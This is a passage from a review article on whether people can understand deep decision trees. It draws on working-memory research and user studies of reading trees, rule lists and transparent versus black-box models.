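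Halford and colleagues gave 30 academics with experience of reading statistical interactions a set of bar graphs with incomplete written descriptions, and asked them to complete the descriptions to match the graphs. They chose this task because people cannot easily split it into smaller ones. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Their confidence also fell as the interactions became more complex, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). One comment about the four-way graphs was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford and colleagues concluded that people can handle at most about four variables at once.

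The experiment was small and used only one kind of display, but it is relevant to the claim that even experts cannot understand a deep tree. The participants knew how to read the graphs and still could not handle more than four variables.

Trees contain interactions too, and the bank's tree has a three-way interaction. Debts above $5,000 lead to a refusal for applicants with low incomes but make no difference for those with high incomes, and this contrast exists only among applicants who have missed no payments. A path with tests on ten different features can express a ten-way interaction. If a bank approves only applicants who pass all ten tests, passing the tenth matters only to someone who has passed the other nine, so its effect depends on every other feature.

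Taken at face value, Halford's result would imply that trees become too hard to understand at a depth of about five, not ten. The comparison is quite close for a full tree of depth five that tests the same five features on every path. Such a tree has 32 leaves, one for each combination of answers, just as the graph of a five-way interaction has 32 bars.

But a high-order interaction can be easy to understand. Anyone can understand that a bank approves only people who pass all ten tests, because they can consider each test separately and every test works the same way. Halford's limit is more likely to apply when the effect of each feature changes from branch to branch without a simple pattern. Halford also warned that people may simplify a task that exceeds their capacity and leave something out. Similarly, someone who studied a large tree might remember that the bank refuses people with high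 debts, forget the branches where it doesn't, and believe they had understood the policy.

### Following one path

A clerk can work out a single prediction without considering ten variables together. At each step, the clerk compares one value with one cut-off and moves to the next test, and can forget the previous answer because the position in the diagram already records it. Halford's term for this is segmentation, which *Planning Following Stroke* describes as splitting a task into simpler parts that a person can handle in succession. Miller likewise listed making several judgments in a row as one of the main ways around the limits he described.

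A long path still gives the clerk more chances to make a mistake. If a clerk misreads one test in a hundred, they have about a 90% chance of getting through 10 tests without an error, and about a 67% chance of getting through 40. These errors come from carelessness or fatigue, and a second clerk could catch them.

Other questions about a tree are harder to split up. To find out whether a higher income ever hurts an applicant, a reader has to compare leaves in different parts of the tree and remember the results of earlier comparisons. Cowan notes that intermediate results take up the same limited capacity as the items a person is trying to hold. This could explain why people struggle to compare each new item in a series with the one three places back, even though they need to remember only three items at a time. Writing the results down would help the reader, but the number of comparisons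 would still grow with the number of leaves.

### Short rules in large trees

*Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* attributes a ceiling of five to nine conditions to Feldman. That range matches Miller's seven plus or minus two. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, studied why some categories are harder to learn than others and proposed no such ceiling.

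In the experiments, 215 people learned to recognize imaginary species of amoeba from features such as the size and shading of their nuclei. They saw all the members and non-members of a species on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified the amoebas one at a time. Feldman used 41 logically distinct types of rule, each based on three or four yes-or-no features.

He measured each rule by the length of the shortest equivalent formula, counting every mention of a feature. "Large and dark, or large and light" shortens to "large", which has a length of one. "Large and dark, or small and light" has a length of four. People made more mistakes as the length increased. The hardest of the six best-known types of rule had a length of ten. It was a small version of the lamp with ten switches, in which membership depended on whether an even number of three features were present.

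This suggests that a large tree for a simple rule is hard to understand only until the reader finds the rule. The rule that refuses a loan if an applicant shows both warning signs in any of five pairs has a length of ten, but its tree has 63 leaves. A reader who recognized the pairs could ignore most of the diagram. But Feldman's participants learned from examples, so the experiments do not show how often people can find a short rule in a large tree. Finding the shortest formula is intractable in general, even for a computer.

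Formula length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Together with whether the smaller or the larger group counted as the species, it explained about half of the variation in performance. In *A note on the complexity of Boolean concepts*, Vigo shortened the formulas for the six best-known types more systematically, and the new lengths no longer predicted which types people find harder. For example, Feldman gave a length of six to a type of rule that can be written with a length of four, as "large and light, or small and round". People find this type harder than "large and dark, or small and light", which also has a length of four.

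Aitkin and Feldman acknowledge that the measure does not extend easily from yes-or-no features to features with more than two values. It also depends on which words a formula may use. The rule for the lamp with ten switches is very long when written with only "and", "or" and "not", but most people would understand it immediately if it were written as "an odd number are up".

### Chunks and expertise

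*George Miller's magical number of immediate memory in retrospect* (Cowan, 2015) quotes an email in which Miller explained that he was less interested in the size of the memory limit than in how people get around it by chunking. His 1956 article gives the example of a trainee telegraph operator, who at first hears each short or long signal separately, then learns to hear letters, and eventually whole words and phrases. The operator still remembers only a few chunks, but each one contains much more of the message.

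Miller also describes an experiment by Sidney Smith, who tested 20 people with strings of binary digits. They could repeat about nine. Smith then taught them to translate groups of digits into single numbers, such as 101 into 5. A few minutes of study increased their spans, but by less than expected, apparently because people lost some of the next group while translating the last one. After a lot of practice, Smith himself could repeat about 40 digits.

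A reader can group a tree's conditions into chunks. In the bank's tree, low income and high debts could become one condition, "overstretched". The whole policy is then to refuse anyone who has missed a payment or is overstretched. But chunking temporarily hides the relationships inside a chunk. *Planning Following Stroke* illustrates this with speed. A driver can read speed from a dial without thinking about distance or time, but the dial doesn't show how speed depends on either. A clerk who thinks only in terms of "overstretched" has to go back to the original conditions to tell an applicant what to change.

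This is why the kind of expertise matters. A cardiologist might recognize five conditions on a path as one familiar diagnosis, while a machine-learning expert would probably see five separate conditions. But the cardiologist benefits only if the path matches a pattern doctors already know, and a standard learning program chooses tests to reduce error, whether or not they form such a pattern.

### Three kinds of load

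Cognitive load theory, which psychologists developed largely through research on teaching, divides the demands on working memory into three kinds. Suppose an auditor has a printed decision tree of depth ten and wants to know whether the bank ever approves applicants under 25 who have missed a payment.

Intrinsic load comes from the number of things the auditor must consider together. She must find every branch that such an applicant could reach and work out which other conditions lead to an approval. *A Cognitive Load Theory (CLT) Analysis of Machine Learning Explainability, Transparency, Interpretability* (2024) says that a person may be able to handle only two or three new, interacting elements.

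Extraneous load comes from how the tree is presented, such as unclear feature names or branches that continue on another page. The same paper shows a diagram of a different kind of model that was too small to read unless enlarged, and then readers could see only part of it. The diagram also showed one variable in many places instead of summarizing it once, which can also happen in a tree when a path tests the same feature repeatedly.

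Germane load is the effort of learning something reusable. If the auditor notices that several branches treat young applicants the same way, she can remember one rule and read the remaining branches faster. A better layout would leave her more capacity for such learning, but it would not reduce the number of conditions that interact.

The 2024 paper argues that advocates of transparent models have given little thought to cognitive load, although some researchers have designed additive models to limit it. Cognitive load theory helps identify what makes a tree hard to understand, but it doesn't specify the depth at which the load becomes too great.

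### Why ten is not a threshold

In his article, Miller suspected that people could perceive about ten dimensions of a stimulus at once, but added that there was no objective evidence for this. His guess was about perception, not the number of conditions in a rule.

Researchers still use path length to estimate the load on working memory. Sabbatini's *A Parametric Model of Cognitive Complexity for Symbolic Knowledge-Based Decision Systems* (2026) proposes a score that rises with the depth of each rule or path, among other factors. Analysts can adjust the score for how much complexity a user can tolerate, which makes sense because the experiments do not support a single limit for all readers. But Sabbatini tested the score by applying it to collections of rules, which cannot show at what depth people stop understanding them.

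Neither Halford nor Feldman had participants read decision trees, but the laboratory evidence gives good reason to expect that people will fail to understand some trees as a whole well before depth ten, when many features interact irregularly. It also suggests that people can understand much deeper trees if the conditions combine simply.

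## Experiments in which people read trees and rules

The most direct evidence on how well people read decision trees comes from Piltaver and colleagues. They had 69 people answer questions about small trees that sort animals into groups such as mammals, birds and insects, using features such as feathers and the number of legs. The trees have 3 to 11 leaves and depths of 2 to 7, and some include tests with three or four possible answers instead of two.

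Most of the 98 questions came from four tasks:

- In the classify task, people saw a table of an animal's features and worked out which group the tree would put it in. This is simulation.
- In the explain task, they said which features would have to change for the tree to put the animal in a different group, which would have to stay the same, and which did not matter. This amounts to finding a contrastive explanation.
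- In the validate task, they checked whether the tree agreed with a general statement, for example that amphibians have a backbone and do not breathe.
- In the discover task, they looked for a property that is unusual within a group. A tree might send most birds to one leaf and the flightless ones to another, and the reader had to notice this.

| Task | Average time | Correct, everyone | Correct, experts | Correct, students |
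|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 17.8 seconds | 97.6% | 99% | about 97% |
| Explain | 27.3 seconds | 87.7% | 96% | 83% |
| Validate | 15.9 seconds | 96.0% | no difference | no difference |
| Discover | 25.9 seconds | 72.8% | 89% | 64% |

The experts had doctorates in data mining. Nineteen of them completed every task, as did seven other IT specialists and 26 students who had taken at least an introductory course in data mining. The remaining 17 people did only the classify task.

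Nearly everyone could follow a path down the tree. The median expert took 13 seconds to classify an animal, and the median student took about two seconds longer. Experts had a much bigger advantage in the explain and discover tasks, which require more than following the answers to a leaf. Training therefore seems to help with the harder questions about a tree, although the experts and students may also have differed in other ways.

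The discover task is most relevant to the claim about depth ten, because it requires people to look through the whole tree. Although the trees had at most 11 leaves, people with doctorates in data mining got about one answer in nine wrong.

The results of the classify task may slightly overstate how well people read trees, because anyone who reads that an animal has feathers knows it is a bird without looking at the tree. Piltaver and colleagues chose a subject that everyone knew so that differences in knowledge would not affect the results, but a bank clerk cannot guess a loan decision this way.

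### Depth, question depth and leaves

Question depth had the most influence of the properties that Piltaver and colleagues varied in the trees and questions. It is the depth of the deepest leaf a reader has to reach to answer a question. In the bank's tree, a question about an applicant with a missed payment has a depth of only one.

For the classify task, the researchers made 18 comparisons in which only the question depth changed. People took significantly longer on the deeper question in 13 of them and rated it significantly harder in 16. Accuracy in the other three tasks also tended to fall on deeper questions, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

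The number of leaves mattered less than question depth when people followed a single path, since they could ignore the rest of the tree. The gap was smaller in the validate and discover tasks, which require reading more of the diagram. This fits Lipton's distinction between simulating one prediction and simulating the whole tree.

Piltaver and colleagues also asked people to rate how easy each of 11 trees was to understand as a whole. They then calculated how closely the average ratings followed various measures of size, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match:

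| Measure of the tree | Correlation with rated difficulty |
|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| Number of nodes (tests and leaves together) | 0.88 |
| Depth | 0.57 |
| Number of answers per test | 0.17 |

Depth is therefore a much worse guide to difficulty than the number of leaves. In a separate comparison, people saw two trees side by side, both with nine leaves, but one two levels deep and the other four. About a third saw no difference in how easy the trees were to understand. Only 29% saw more than a slight difference, and they split about equally over which tree was easier. By contrast, more than 90% found a tree with four leaves easier than one with ten.

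The position of the leaves also seems to matter. Piltaver and colleagues devised a score that adds up the number of possible answers at every test on the path to each leaf. It correlated with the ratings at 0.90, and at 0.94 when leaves covering more cases were given more weight. The researchers suggest that people prefer trees in which the most common cases have short paths. But people rated only 11 trees, so the difference between 0.90 and 0.94 is weak evidence for this.

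People took longer to check statements that contained a negation, and made more mistakes on them. Negation had a larger effect than greater question depth or more leaves. Trees contain many negations, because every "no" branch is one. For example, the last path to approval in the bank's tree applies to applicants who have not missed a payment, do not earn more than $40,000 and do not owe more than $5,000. Rewriting these conditions positively, as in "earns $40,000 or less", might make such a path easier to read.

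Piltaver and colleagues warn against extending their results to larger trees. On average, people did not rate even the largest of the 11 trees as difficult to understand, so the experiment did not include trees so large that people might fail to understand them. The researchers limited the size to keep the text readable on a screen, and argued that people rarely use large trees in practice.

A full tree of depth ten has 1,024 leaves, making it far larger than any tree in the experiment. At 13 seconds per leaf, an expert would need roughly 3.7 hours to go through them all and, with the experts' error rate of 1%, would get about ten wrong. It could take longer because the paths would be longer than those in the experiment, or less time if the expert took the leaves in order and did not have to start from the top each time. After going through every leaf, the expert would still have to work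 out how the leaves fit together.

### Trees compared with tables and rule lists

People may find the same rules easier to use in another format. In 2011, Huysmans and colleagues compared decision trees with sets of rules and with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and the prediction for each. According to Piltaver and colleagues, participants classified cases, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence.

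The results favoured tables in which every case matches exactly one entry. The participants were all business students who had never used any of the formats, and the models predicted only two classes. The results are therefore good evidence about beginners, but experienced readers of trees might do better with trees.

In another experiment from 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 50 students which of two models was easier to understand. The students tended to prefer trees to rules. The experiment recorded only their opinions and did not test whether they could use the models they preferred.

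In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) tested readers with more relevant training, 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students saw two models that approximated the same black box, which predicted patients' risk of diabetes. One was a decision tree with 31 nodes (15 tests and 16 leaves), and the other was a rule list laid out like a computer program. Among other things, the students had to work out what would change a prediction and identify groups of patients at high risk. The researchers asked them to skip any question they could not answer within one or two minutes.

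Bastani and colleagues concluded that the tree was at least as interpretable as the rule list. It also matched the black box more closely. One possible reason the tree was no harder to read is that the path to a leaf includes all the conditions. To work out which patients the sixth rule in a list covers, a reader has to exclude everyone covered by the first five.

The experiment shows that people with technical training can answer questions about a tree with 16 leaves in a minute or two. The tree's depth could be anywhere from 4 to 15, depending on its shape. But the finding that the tree was as interpretable as a rule list only compares the two models, and does not establish that the students understood either one well.

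### What takes time in a set of rules

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), a group at Harvard and Google, measured which kinds of complexity slow people down. For *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, they recruited 600 people online and gave them rules about the tastes of imaginary aliens, for example that an alien wants fruit and grains on a windy weekend. Participants saw the situation and a suggested meal, and decided whether the meal agreed with the rules. In a second version, the aliens had symptoms and needed medicines. The researchers used aliens so that nobody could answer from what they already knew.

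Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, repeated the experiment with 900 new recruits and added two tasks. In one, people came up with a suitable meal or medicine themselves. In the other, they said whether changing one fact about the situation would affect whether a suggestion was right.

Both teams varied the number of rules, up to ten, and the number of items in the outcome of each rule. They also varied how often the relevant conditions appeared and how many intermediate concepts a reader had to use. For example, one line might define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", so the reader would have to look up "windy" before applying the rule about weekends. The table gives the estimated extra time for each addition, as a range across the food and medical versions.

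| Addition | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 3.3 to 3.8 seconds | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in a rule's outcome | 1.3 to 1.7 seconds | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept | 4.6 to 8.4 seconds | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.1 to 2.4 seconds | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds |

New concepts slowed people the most, and this was the only one of these four effects that was clearly significant in both versions of both experiments. The effect of adding rules is less certain. It was strong in the first experiment, but for the second, the paper's text and results table are inconsistent about which version showed a significant effect. Repetition had no significant effect in the second experiment. Lage and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers have worked to reduce overlap between rules,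 and might do better to focus on length and on how they introduce concepts.

The technical report *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) predicted that people would work faster when a recurring combination of conditions had a name, because the name would shorten the rules. Instead, people were 8 to 15 seconds faster when each rule spelled the combination out in full.

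This result shows a limit to how much chunking can help someone read a tree. Calling low income and high debts "overstretched" makes the bank's policy shorter, but readers who don't know the term have to look it up. The aliens' concepts were arbitrary and people met each one only briefly, so the concepts never became familiar chunks of the kind Miller described. A loan officer who had used "overstretched" for years might well benefit from it. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether familiarity reverses the effect, and mention an earlier experiment by Schmid and colleagues in which recognizable intermediate concepts sometimes saved time.

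People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to work out the effect of a change than to work out a prediction, and they made more mistakes. To work out the effect, they had to apply the rules to both the original and the changed situation, then compare the results.

Adding complexity had little effect on accuracy in either experiment, but this does not show that people can cope with any amount of it. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder questions mostly took longer. They also excluded people who failed the practice questions. Lage and colleagues kept only 367 of their 900 recruits. Some of the others were probably rushing to get paid, but Lage and colleagues also thought the tasks were hard for lay people. The timings therefore come only from people who could already handle short sets of rules.

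### Reading a tree and remembering it

In all these experiments, the model stayed on the screen while people answered. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) also tested what people could do after it was removed. Their 340 participants tried to predict the output of a small neural network that judged either wine quality or whether mushrooms were edible. Each wine or mushroom had six features.

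One group learned about the network from a decision tree, and another from a linear model that gave a weight for each feature. For a third group, each trial used one or the other at random. The trees had a depth of only two or three, and the linear models used three or six features. Each person first made 40 predictions, seeing the network's answer after each one. They then did 40 trials in which they had to change one feature so that the network would give a different answer. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others. (The paper gives a total of 27,600 trials, although 340 people doing 80 trials each makes 27,200.)

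People who learned from the tree did much better when they could see it:

| Data | Tree visible | Tree hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 78.7% correct | 63.9% correct |
| Wine | 74.8% correct | 63.9% correct |

Guessing would give a score of 50%. The researchers chose cases in which the explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, so someone who followed the tree perfectly would have scored 90%. People scored well below that even when they could see a tree of depth two or three. When the tree was hidden, they lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

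Hiding the weights made no significant difference. On the wine data, people who had learned the weights scored 72.3% from memory, compared with 63.9% for those who had learned the tree. On the mushroom data, the weights were not much help even when visible, and people using them scored only 65.6%. Rawshan and colleagues think the tree worked better for mushrooms partly because the features' effects are less linear and partly because the mushroom tree was slightly smaller.

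Before the main experiment, the researchers asked 24 students to think aloud while doing similar tasks. Their comments suggest why trees are harder to remember. Some students using weights ignored the exact numbers and remembered only whether a feature pushed the answer up or down, which was often enough for a reasonable guess. Students using a tree had to remember which feature to test first, its cut-off and which branch to take, and then the same details for the next test. One of them explained a mistake by saying, "I compared it with 0.56, but I should compare with 0.72".

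Finding a change was harder than making a prediction. On the wine data, people who had learned the weights succeeded in 43.6% of trials, while those who had learned the tree succeeded in 26.8%. The groups did not differ significantly on the mushroom data.

People may have scored low with trees even when they read them correctly, because a change counted as successful only if it altered the network's answer, and the tree only approximated the network. Suppose the tree puts the cut-off for alcohol at 11%, but the network's answer for a particular wine changes at 12%. Someone who raised the alcohol to 11.1% would have used the tree correctly and still failed. People who learned from trees did tend to make smaller changes, probably because they remembered the cut-offs. The bank's tree does not have this problem, because it makes the decisions itself.

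### A model of how people use the explanations

Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer model of a person doing these tasks, called CoXAM. It stores each piece of an explanation as a separate memory, which grows stronger with use and fades with time. The strength of a memory is

ln(sum of 1/√t over all past uses) − mismatches + random noise,

where t is the time since each use and "mismatches" counts the ways in which the memory differs from what the person is trying to recall. If the strength is below a threshold, the person cannot recall it.

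The model stores a linear formula as one memory per feature. For a tree, it stores the feature and the cut-off at each test, where each of the two branches leads, and the prediction at each leaf. A full tree of depth three therefore takes 36 memories, compared with six for the longest linear formula in the experiment. By the same count, a full tree of depth ten would take 5,116. A person following one path from memory would need to recall 31 of these, and could reach the wrong leaf if they forgot any of them.

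CoXAM then chooses among the strategies that the 24 students had described, such as adding up weights roughly or following the tree test by test. It tries to maximize

chance of a correct answer − γ × time taken.

A person with a high γ wants to finish quickly and will accept more mistakes. The researchers adjusted γ and two other settings to fit each participant's answers in each task. The results closely matched average human accuracy on the prediction task, with a correlation of 0.91 across 12 conditions and a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. On the task of finding a change, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error was 5.5 points.

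According to the model, in about 43% of the trials where people who had learned from trees had to find a change, they stopped reasoning about the tree and repeated a change they had made earlier. This was quick but usually wrong. Some of the students who thought aloud had said they did this, but the researchers inferred the percentage from the model rather than observing it.

The close fit is also limited evidence for the model, because the researchers compared it with answers they had already used to adjust it. CoXAM's explanation of why trees are hard to remember is plausible, but it would be stronger if the model predicted how well a new group of people would do with a tree of depth five or six. In the experiment, the difference between depth two and depth three had no significant effect.

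### Following a path of ten tests

At least one experiment, reported in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2019), used a tree with a path of ten tests. The researchers asked 1,000 people online to work out the answers of decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had done their best. Each person worked out a model's yes-or-no answer for one case, then again after one of the numbers changed slightly.

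The researchers invented the data so that nobody could use prior knowledge, and gave the features names such as a and b. In three of the four datasets, the boundary between yes and no was slanted, as in the example of savings and debts. Slanted boundaries tend to make trees large, and the researchers also put no limit on depth. In the example tree they print, one case reaches a leaf after five tests and another after ten.

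| Model | First case correct | Changed case correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Friedler and colleagues tested whether people could get the right answer using each model, where guessing would give 50% on each case. People did best with the trees, although the data suited logistic regression perfectly. A tree only requires comparing numbers, whereas the other models required people to multiply and add them. The experiment did not test whether people noticed that the right answer depends on a simple weighted sum.

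For people using a tree, the changed case was no harder than the first, because they only had to follow another path. Rawshan and colleagues instead asked people to find a suitable change themselves.

The 77% for trees is much lower than the 97.6% in Piltaver's classify task, even though Friedler's participants had only two answers to choose from. Several differences could explain the gap. Friedler's participants were members of the public, the features had no meaning, and some of the trees were probably much larger. The experiments do not show how much each difference contributed.

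Friedler and colleagues wanted a single measure of difficulty that would work for all three models, and proposed counting the operations a computer performs to reach an answer. For a tree, the computer looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and makes a comparison at every test, then performs two more operations at the end. In their example, this gives

operations = 3 × (tests on the path) + 2,

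or 17 operations for the path of five tests and 32 for the path of ten. Across the experiment, people took longer and made more mistakes as the number of operations increased. For a tree, the count is simply question depth on a different scale, so the result agrees with Piltaver's. It also adds evidence that accuracy falls, which Piltaver's smaller experiment could not establish.

This is still limited evidence about depth ten. Friedler and colleagues do not report separately how many people got the ten-test path right. The example tree also has only two features, so the ten tests on that path reduce to one range per feature. A path with ten different features would be a harder test of understanding.

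### The sizes and readers that researchers have tested

The experiments differ in the size of their models and in who read them:

| Experiment | Readers | Largest model or longest path |
|---|---|---|
| Piltaver | 69 students, data-mining experts and IT specialists | Trees with 11 leaves and a depth of up to seven |
| Bastani and colleagues | 46 graduate students with machine-learning training | Tree with 16 leaves |
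| Narayanan and colleagues | 452 people online, after exclusions | Ten rules |
| Lage and colleagues | 367 people online, after exclusions | Ten rules |
| Rawshan and colleagues | 340 people online, after exclusions | Trees with a depth of three |
| Friedler and colleagues | 930 people online, after exclusions | Path of ten tests in the example tree |

No published experiment appears to have tested whether anyone can understand a whole tree with hundreds of leaves, or whether understanding drops beyond depth ten.

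There is especially little evidence about experts. The participants trained in data mining or machine learning read trees with at most 16 leaves, while a binary tree of depth ten can have 1,024. None of the experiments tested doctors, judges or loan officers on trees from their own fields.

The experiments also gave people little time with each model. Piltaver's participants spent about 29 minutes on average answering questions about all the trees combined, and Bastani's had a minute or two per question. An auditor might study a single tree for days, take notes and test ideas against it. Nobody seems to have measured how much of a large tree an expert could understand under those conditions.

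## Experiments comparing transparent models with black boxes

People usually read a model so that they can use it. A loan officer, for example, has to decide when to follow a prediction and when to overrule it, and she can work out what the model will predict without knowing whether the prediction is right. Several experiments have therefore compared people who can see how a model works with people who see only its answers.

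### One price model shown in four ways

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) made the most thorough comparison in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, running four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. They preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting any data.

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model. They could see eight features of each apartment, such as its size, its number of bathrooms and its distance from the subway. Some people had a model that used only two of the features, and others had one that used all eight. In each case, half could see the formula and half could not. The two-feature formula was

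price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The researchers gave the eight-feature model the same weights for bathrooms and size as the other model. They then chose ordinary apartments for which the two models gave the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000. The four groups therefore saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the display differed. A fifth group had no model.

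The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After practising on ten apartments, they went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers measured three outcomes:

- Simulation: how far the guess was from the model's prediction.
- Following the model: how far a person's own estimate was from the model's prediction. For ordinary apartments it paid to stay close, because the model was more accurate than the participants.
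- Catching mistakes: the same distance, but for two unusual apartments that the model priced far too high. Here it was better to move away.

The table gives the average results for the ten ordinary apartments.

| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, formula visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
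| Two features, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, formula visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight features, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

As the researchers had predicted, people were best at simulating the visible two-feature model. The researchers had also predicted that people would follow this model more closely than the hidden eight-feature model, but they found no significant difference. Having any model made people's estimates more accurate, but they would have done better by copying the model's predictions.

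People who saw the two-feature formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people whose eight-feature formula was hidden. They did not act on this extra confidence, and the difference did not reappear in the second experiment.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

The last apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented it to exploit a weakness in the model's formula, which adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment. The model priced it at about $1.5 million, but would have priced it at $816,000 with one bathroom. An invented apartment has no true selling price, but the researchers were confident that the model's price was much too high.

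They expected people who could see the formula to be better at noticing this, but those people were worse. The average estimates were $1.38 million and $1.48 million in the two groups that could see the formula, and $1.25 million and $1.36 million in the two that couldn't. Even the lowest of these is far above $816,000, so most people probably corrected only part of the error.

The other unusual apartment was a real one, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the two-feature model overpriced by $541,000. The groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction. However, people who had seen a formula gave final estimates further from the actual price than those who had not. People with no model came closest of all, although the model had improved estimates for ordinary apartments.

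In the second experiment, 750 new participants did the same tasks with prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. For the first experiment, the researchers had predicted only that the groups would differ in catching mistakes. This time they predicted that a visible formula would make people worse at catching mistakes, and they were right for the three-bathroom apartment, so that finding is unlikely to be due to chance.

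It also supports Sokol and Flach's view that simulation does not prove understanding. Anyone who can do the arithmetic in the two-feature formula can work out that two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to the predicted price of a tiny apartment, but they can do so without asking whether that makes sense.

### Information overload

The third experiment, with 1,000 new recruits, used a different measure of how closely people followed the model. Participants first estimated the prices of all twelve apartments without knowing that there would be a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The measure, called weight of advice, is

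|final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, people did not follow the visible two-feature model significantly more than the hidden eight-feature one. But this time, seeing the formula did not make them worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

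Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they chose their own price. People who could see the two-feature formula had guessed accurately, so for the three-bathroom apartment the number on their screen was much too high. People who couldn't see the formula had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. In the third experiment, people saw their own first estimate instead.

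The other reason is information overload. The researchers use this term to mean that a crowded display draws attention away from the apartment itself, which is different from having too much to hold in working memory. In the third experiment, people had already looked at every apartment before any formula appeared.

The fourth experiment tested the overload account on 800 people. It used only the two-feature model, and participants did not guess the model's prediction, so they could not anchor on their guesses. Half the participants saw a message flagging the unusual apartments as possible outliers. The researchers also added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

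| Average estimate | Formula visible | Formula hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no message | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet, with message | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, no message | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet, with message | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who could see the formula again corrected the model by about $110,000 less for each apartment. When the message was shown, this difference disappeared for the larger apartment and was too small to rule out chance for the other. These results are consistent with the formula distracting people from the bathrooms and the message bringing their attention back.

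The evidence for overload is still indirect, because the researchers did not record what people looked at. A formula with two weights is also not much information. People may instead find a price more convincing when they can see how the model calculated it, and a warning could weaken that effect too. The fourth experiment shows that anchoring on a guess is not the whole explanation, but it does not show whether people were distracted or too easily convinced.

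The visible eight-feature model, which gave people the most to read, provides further support. In the first two experiments, people who saw it were worst at simulating the model, followed it least when following would have helped, and made the least accurate estimates. According to an earlier version of the paper by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, these comparisons were not preregistered. The researchers made them after seeing the results of the fourth experiment, so they are weaker evidence than the planned tests. The loss of accuracy was also small. In the first experiment, the best and worst groups with a model differed in accuracy by about $16,000, roughly 1% of the average price, while the gap in simulation was $129,000.

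If people miss errors because they look at the model too soon, judging the case first should help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend trying this. A *Nature Medicine* study of clinical diagnosis also suggests that users may over-rely on AI less often if they commit to a hypothesis before seeing its output, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026).

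All four experiments used a linear model, and a tree might give different results. Friedler and colleagues found that people work out a tree's answer more easily than a logistic regression's, so a visible tree might be easier to simulate than a visible formula. But a tree with dozens of leaves takes up far more of the screen than two weights. If overload is the cause, such a tree could distract people even more.

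### Interpretable models in education and housing

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) included a decision tree among the models they compared in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They ran two surveys, each with 168 participants. In one, people who worked in schools answered questions about a model that predicts which students will fail their final year. In the other, people who worked in real estate answered questions about a model that predicts whether a house will sell for at least $645,000.

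Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees. Only some participants saw the forest with SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. For each model, participants predicted its output for one student or house and named the feature that had the most influence on its predictions overall.

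People did not do significantly better with the interpretable models than with the black boxes on either task. They also rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Bell and colleagues concluded that black boxes may be just as explainable to the people who use them, and compared using one to operating a television without knowing how it produces a picture.

However, the models differed in ways the averages don't show. In the housing survey, people predicted the tree's answers significantly better than those of the linear regression or the random forest without SHAP. In the education survey, no other model differed significantly from the tree. The tree therefore did well on simulation, and the linear regression was the weaker of the two interpretable models.

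The black boxes were also partly transparent. For every model, participants saw how important each feature was overall, which is exactly what they were asked about in the second task. In the first task, some participants may have relied on what they already knew. For example, a teacher doesn't need to understand any model to guess that a student with poor grades will fail.

People did worst with the tree when they had to name the most important feature. Many chose the feature in the first test, or one near the bottom of the diagram, even though the instructions gave the importance of each feature. In the housing survey, 30 people chose the size of the living area, 24 the size of the house above ground, and 20 the house's grade. With the linear regression, 71 of 84 people chose the grade.

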